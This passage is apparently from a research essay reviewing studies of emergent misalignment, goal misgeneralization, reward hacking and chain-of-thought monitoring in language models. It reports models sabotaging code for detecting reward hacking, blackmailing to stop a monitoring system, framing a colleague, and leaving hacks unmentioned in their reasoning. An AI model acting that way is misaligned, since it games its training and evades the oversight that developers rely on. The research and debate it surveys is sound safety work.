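These agents were generally competent, since they could handle levels they had never seen, but it is less clear that they had inner goals. Langosco and colleagues count behaviour as goal-directed if a system pursuing some reward would be more likely to produce it than a mechanism without one. A rule such as "always go right" might meet that standard without representing a goal. The researchers also found that the agent's two parts, one that chose moves and one that estimated future reward, had learned different proxies.

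Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins placed anywhere in the level. The original training levels had also varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the end. Developers who don't know which kind of variation matters can't be sure of including it.

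Small networks that do arithmetic show more clearly how a general rule can replace a narrow one. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed a small transformer that had learned addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 112. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. Like the network that learned division, it solved the unseen problems only long after it had memorised the training sums.

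The general method works like a clock. To add 5 hours to 9 o'clock, one can turn the hand from 270° by another 150°, which gives 420°, or 60°, the position of 2 o'clock. The network represented each number as a position on several circles and combined two positions using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

where w determines how fast a circle turns. Each possible answer c then received a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. This method took shape gradually while the network was still failing on new sums. A penalty on large weights then helped to remove the memorised answers, much as connection costs prevented overfitting in the simulated gene networks.

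The clock is a general concept and matches what the researchers wanted, because few other rules could both fit their examples and keep the penalty low. The training of language models usually allows more alternatives.

### Insecure code and a malicious character

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o by training the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw the answer did not mention. When they then asked the model eight selected questions unrelated to programming, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as praising the idea of AI enslaving humans, while the original GPT-4o gave almost none. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code to use in a security class, the same code no longer implied that its writer meant harm, and the broad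 misconduct did not appear.

OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect and extended it to other subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and the matching sets of correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme.

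Reinforcement learning had the same effect when it rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example, so the rewards could hardly have specified a whole malicious personality. Wang and colleagues therefore think the training drew on one that the model already represented.

To look for it, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activity as a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable topic or style. Out of 2.1 million features, the researchers picked 1,000 that had become more active after fine-tuning, then strengthened each one to see its effect. Of the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment, the most powerful was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text is active on speech by morally dubious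 characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

An invented calculation shows why a narrow signal might bring out a whole character. Suppose a model's answers reflect a 99 per cent expectation that the speaker is a helpful assistant and a 1 per cent expectation that the speaker is malicious. A helpful assistant slips insecure code into an ordinary answer 5 per cent of the time, a malicious one 90 per cent. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 18. If the user asked for insecure code, both kinds of speaker would supply it 90 per cent of the time, and the odds would not change:

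| Insecure answers in training | Chance of malice, ordinary requests | Chance of malice, requests for insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 15% | 1% |
| 2 | 77% | 1% |
| 3 | 98% | 1% |

A third possible speaker is helpful in everything except code. It predicts the training examples as well as the malicious speaker does, so no number of examples can distinguish the two. If it was ten times less likely than the malicious speaker at the start, it remains so after training. Gradient descent does not literally calculate such odds, but the same ambiguity remains, and what the model learned earlier affects how training resolves it.

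Some direct evidence suggests that the broad solution is easier to learn. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite an earlier finding that training reaches general misalignment more efficiently and stably than narrow misalignment. They tried different learning-rate schedules to find a model that fitted bad financial advice equally well without misbehaving elsewhere, but none produced one.

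Other models have such features too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four models with public parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Afterwards, between 17 and 35 per cent of the models' answers to general questions were misaligned. In the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature was enough to make 62 per cent of answers misaligned. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect in the three models where the researchers tried this. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, they found stories about villains and domination.

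However, fine-tuning on such stories did not reliably make a model misaligned, whereas fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Part of the effect may depend on the format, since answering a user is something the assistant does, while a story about a villain is only text for the model to predict.

### Erosion or a new character

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that training on insecure code wears away the model's earlier alignment. The misconduct would then be behaviour the model already had before developers trained it to be helpful and harmless.

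One experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives this some support. They fine-tuned models on chemistry answers people posted on a public website. The answers with the most negative votes caused more misalignment, but even those with the most positive votes caused some, and it is hard to see what malice a model could have inferred from good chemistry answers.

Two other results suggest that erosion is not the whole explanation. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, misalignment was below half a per cent after fine-tuning on correct advice. Wang and colleagues also used a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It already misbehaved in a few narrow areas, but the misbehaviour became general only after fine-tuning on wrong answers. Both explanations are probably partly right, in proportions that depend on the model and the data.

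On either explanation, the result was broader than the training examples. It is best described as a general concept of a certain kind of speaker coming to shape the model's answers. It is weaker evidence of a general goal, because most answers remained harmless and the misconduct took different forms in different models. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. The tests also did not require a model to pursue one aim through a series of actions.

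The change was also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues retrained the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked almost as well. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code, so the retraining had removed the general misalignment more thoroughly than the habit that led to it.

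### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Developers don't deliberately train commercial models on insecure code, but they sometimes reward cheating by accident. Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way the developers did not intend, such as ending a program before the tests can run. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model information about possible cheats and trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments of the kind Anthropic uses, choosing ones that were open to cheating.

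As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing coding exercises. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Such sabotage is closer to goal-directed behaviour than a sinister answer to a question is, because it involves acting on files over several steps.

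The researchers then repeated the training after adding a line to the instructions that described cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated almost every time, but other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Although the rewards were the same, the new line changed what cheating implied, just as a user's request changes what writing insecure code implies.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this method on simpler traits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instructions included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once that instruction was removed, but often still in capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. In their experiments with insecure code,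 training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment, though the model still wrote insecure code. A similarly worded instruction that did not mention the flaw had no such benefit.

The method does not remove a trait completely. Tan and colleagues found that a later instruction such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misconduct in models treated this way. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites further work in which fixed training instructions made both wanted and unwanted traits depend on features of the instructions. A trait that seems gone may therefore return when a request has certain wording.

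*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) repeated the main result with Llama-3.3-70B, a model with public parameters. The study used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that honest solutions would fail. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on ten measures, including blackmailing someone to stop a monitoring system and framing a colleague. When an instruction permitted cheating, the models' scores stayed close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

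They also tested whether developers could give a model this attitude in advance. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. When questioned, the model then approved of reward hacking, even when the researchers argued against it. Yet after learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents. All four of its training runs scored higher for misalignment than all five of theirs, which would happen by chance once in 126 times.

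The same technique did work when it created a new association. Documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views led models to adopt those views after they learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents do not easily override an existing association, like the one between cheating and bad character. A developer who only questioned the model would have thought the documents had worked.

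Other results are more mixed. In Wang and colleagues' own experiment on real coding tasks, reward hacking led to more deception and sabotage of oversight but not to broad misalignment. Some replications of the Anthropic experiment on other open models produced reliable cheating but only inconsistent misconduct elsewhere, and Jose and Stastny cite a replication in which permission to cheat made no measurable difference. The spread of reward hacking is therefore real, but it depends on the model, the tasks and what the model has already learned about cheating.

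Removing the offending examples may not be enough to prevent unwanted traits. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) examined traits that Google's Gemini picked up from training on another model's answers, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in a highly contrived test. For some small groups of prompts, replacing the answers with those of a different model removed the traits, but deleting the prompts altogether did not. They could not identify which features of the answers passed the traits on.

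### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally interfered with this monitoring in one training run, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, the model discussed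 its hacks about as often at the end as at the start.

Suppose the model used 1,000 hacks at the start and 1,260 at the end, the same 26 per cent increase. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459, and openly discussed ones would have fallen from 888 to about 801. A reader judging by the change in wording would then infer a large improvement, although the model cheated more than before and most of the decline in talk of hacking came from other changes in how it wrote.

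Training had acted on what it scored, so reasoning that happened not to mention a shortcut escaped the penalty and became more common, just as moths that mated before the breeder inspected them did. The model did not need to intend to conceal anything. The run was small and Google did not use it for any product, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models. The direction of the effect is what one would expect from any process that penalises reporting an act more effectively than the act itself.

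### Whether different networks reach the same concepts

If networks with different designs and training form the same general concepts, developers can predict more about what a new network will contain. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that capable networks are converging on a shared representation of the world. They compared models of images with models of text, using about 1,000 captioned pictures. For each picture, they listed the ten others that the image model represented most similarly, then did the same for its caption using the text model. The score is the average share of entries that the two lists had in common. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance. Better language models scored higher, and the highest score was about 0.16.

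A score of 0.16 is far above chance, but it means the two lists typically shared fewer than two of their ten pictures. The convergence is therefore partial, at least by this measure.

Evidence from research on misalignment is similarly mixed. In all four models that Vetter and colleagues studied, harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions, and weakened features for refusal and empathy. The models had similar concepts, but these controlled behaviour to different extents. One feature dominated in Gemma 3, several had strong effects in Gemma 2, and few in Llama or Qwen had any.

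Even on modular addition, networks do not always find the same method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that modest changes to a network's design could lead it to average the two positions on the circle instead of adding the angles. The average lies on a line through the circle's centre, and that line still identifies the right answer. Similarly, the evolved and trained networks that drew the same skull had little in common internally.

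When models converge, their shared history may be part of the reason. Most language models are transformers trained on much of the same web text, so their agreement is weak evidence about a system built or trained differently. Agreement between image and text models is more informative, because the two kinds of data have little in common except the world they depict.

Convergence on concepts would not settle the dispute about goals, because it would support both sides equally. Critics of the argument from evolution expect AI systems to have a concept of human values during training. Soares expects different kinds of training to produce the same effective ways of thinking while leaving open what a system uses them for. For example, a model needs a good concept of a malicious character to avoid playing one, and emergent misalignment shows that the same concept can come to guide its behaviour.

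### Direct evidence in place of an analogy

Some critics think these experiments have made the comparison with evolution unnecessary. They argue that a broad comparison might have been a reasonable starting point in 2005, but that researchers can now train a network and observe how it generalises, and even poor evidence of this kind is better than the analogy.

Others add that the argument never depended on evolution. Its claim is that a low loss does not determine how a system will behave outside training. Human evolution is one example, and the CoinRun experiment is another, with the advantage that anyone can repeat it.

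In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that Yudkowsky and Soares predict alien motives in AI systems trained by present methods, yet offer almost no evidence from such systems. Yudkowsky and Soares's examples include a model that blackmailed someone in a test, a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" and another that flattered its users. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reply that these are all recognisably human behaviours. They also cite millions of daily conversations in which models behave well in situations their training never covered, and note that developers have made successive models more controllable by finding and correcting faults.

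The studies of persona features support part of this, because the misaligned models drew on villains from human stories rather than on anything alien. But one commenter on the essay observes that preferences can be dangerous without being alien, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims could also cause a disaster.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard good behaviour in current chatbots as weak evidence, because companies trained them repeatedly until they sounded friendly. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu answer that one could raise the same doubt about a colleague who brings biscuits to the office, since generosity and a plot to poison everyone would look alike at first. The comparison is only partly fair, because people have long experience of colleagues, who are built much like them and haven't been trained on the tests used to judge them. Questioning Jose and Stastny's model, for example,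 gave the wrong impression of how later training would turn out.

The main reply to the critics is that future systems may differ from those tested so far. Another commenter argues that some failures will appear only in very capable systems. If a person can think of a strategy for deceiving the developers that current models could not carry out, a more capable model might think of it and succeed, and experiments on today's models can't rule this out. The commenter also complains that when researchers deliberately produce a failure to show that it could happen, people dismiss it as artificial.

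This reply is good, but the analogy is still weak evidence. Human evolution is only one case, it involved a different learning process, and the causes of the human leap in ability are disputed. It does offer an example of a system whose abilities grew enormously after its basic motives had formed, which no laboratory experiment has reproduced. The experiments are better evidence on nearly everything else, including how the effects of narrow training signals spread, which interventions limit the spread and which tests fail to detect it.

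Researchers can also look for trends that extend the direct evidence to future systems. In one set of synthetic tasks, fine-tuning a model to cheat where little was at stake raised its rate of successful cheating from 28 to 78 per cent where the harm would be serious, and the effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, so that developers can test explanations they have mostly just debated. If broad misconduct spread more readily in each more capable generation of models, that would support the pessimists' prediction, and the opposite trend would count against it. Neither trend would show what happens once a system can reliably tell a test from real use, because its behaviour in tests might then no longer be a guide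 to its behaviour in real use.
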